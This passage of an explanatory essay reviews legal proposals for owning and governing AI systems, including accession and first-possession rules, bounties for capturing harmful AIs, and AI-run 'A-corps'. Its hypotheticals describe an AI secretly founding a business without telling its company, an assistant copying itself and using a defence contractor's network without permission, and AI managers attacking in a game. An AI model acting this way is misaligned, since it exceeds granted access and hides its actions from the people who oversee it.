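If only the most capable systems had rights, the first developer to build one would have to give it a share of the returns, while rivals with weaker models kept everything. This would work like a tax on the prize for winning the race and should slow it. But if only one country granted these rights, developers elsewhere would still keep all their returns, and investment could move to them.

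### AI systems without an owner

Fagan would keep AI systems as property and make sure each has an owner. If an AI has a known maker, he would apply accession, the rule that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. In his example, a company tells its AI to make a profit. The AI discovers several inventions and, without telling the company, sets up a business that uses them in medical software. Fagan would give the business and its profits to the company, because neither would exist without the AI the company built. Courts might not agree, since the UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's similar claim to inventions made by his AI, DABUS.

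Some AI systems may have no known maker. A company could lose track of one, or hide its connection to one to avoid taxes and liability. If the AI runs on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it runs on rented cloud servers, he would apply the rule of first possession and give it to whoever first got past its encryption and took control. The new owner would have to pay its taxes and answer for any harm. Legislators would have to change anti-hacking laws, which now forbid such captures.

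This rule has a weakness when the maker has deliberately hidden the AI. The maker may still have the encryption key, and so could capture the AI more easily than anyone else. It could reclaim an AI that had become profitable and leave a harmful one for somebody else to deal with. A court could prevent this by refusing ownership to anyone who had hidden the AI, but it would first have to identify them.

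Few people would want to own an AI that hacks computers or impersonates people, so Fagan proposes bounties for capturing or eliminating harmful systems. Suppose hunting for one costs each team $2 million. If three equally skilled teams compete and only the winner collects, the bounty must be at least $6 million for taking part to be worthwhile. A government should be willing to pay that to prevent $50 million of damage. But a large bounty could tempt someone to release a harmful AI in order to catch it.

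### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues begin with how hard it is to work out which AI did something. In their story, a household's AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts responsibility for the one that approved the connection.

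An A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, is a proposed kind of company that AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, but it could act only through digital keys. The AI in charge could give other agents limited keys, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the keys back to the company and its owners.

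The AI managers would own nothing, but they would depend on the company's money for computing power. A fine would reduce that money, so a competent manager would have reason to obey the law and to give important keys only to agents it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money.

A-corps would probably affect the race less than AI ownership would, because people would still own the profits. For the same reason, A-corps would do less to prevent conflict in Salib and Goldstein's game. An owner who can withdraw the money or close the company can also end whatever its AI managers are trying to achieve, so the managers have less future trade to lose by attacking.

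Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. A developer could exploit this by putting a risky agent into an A-corp with almost no money. Courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues urge them to do so readily with A-corps. The plan would also need changes to company law. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human, and the Ohio bill would prevent an AI from leading any kind of business.
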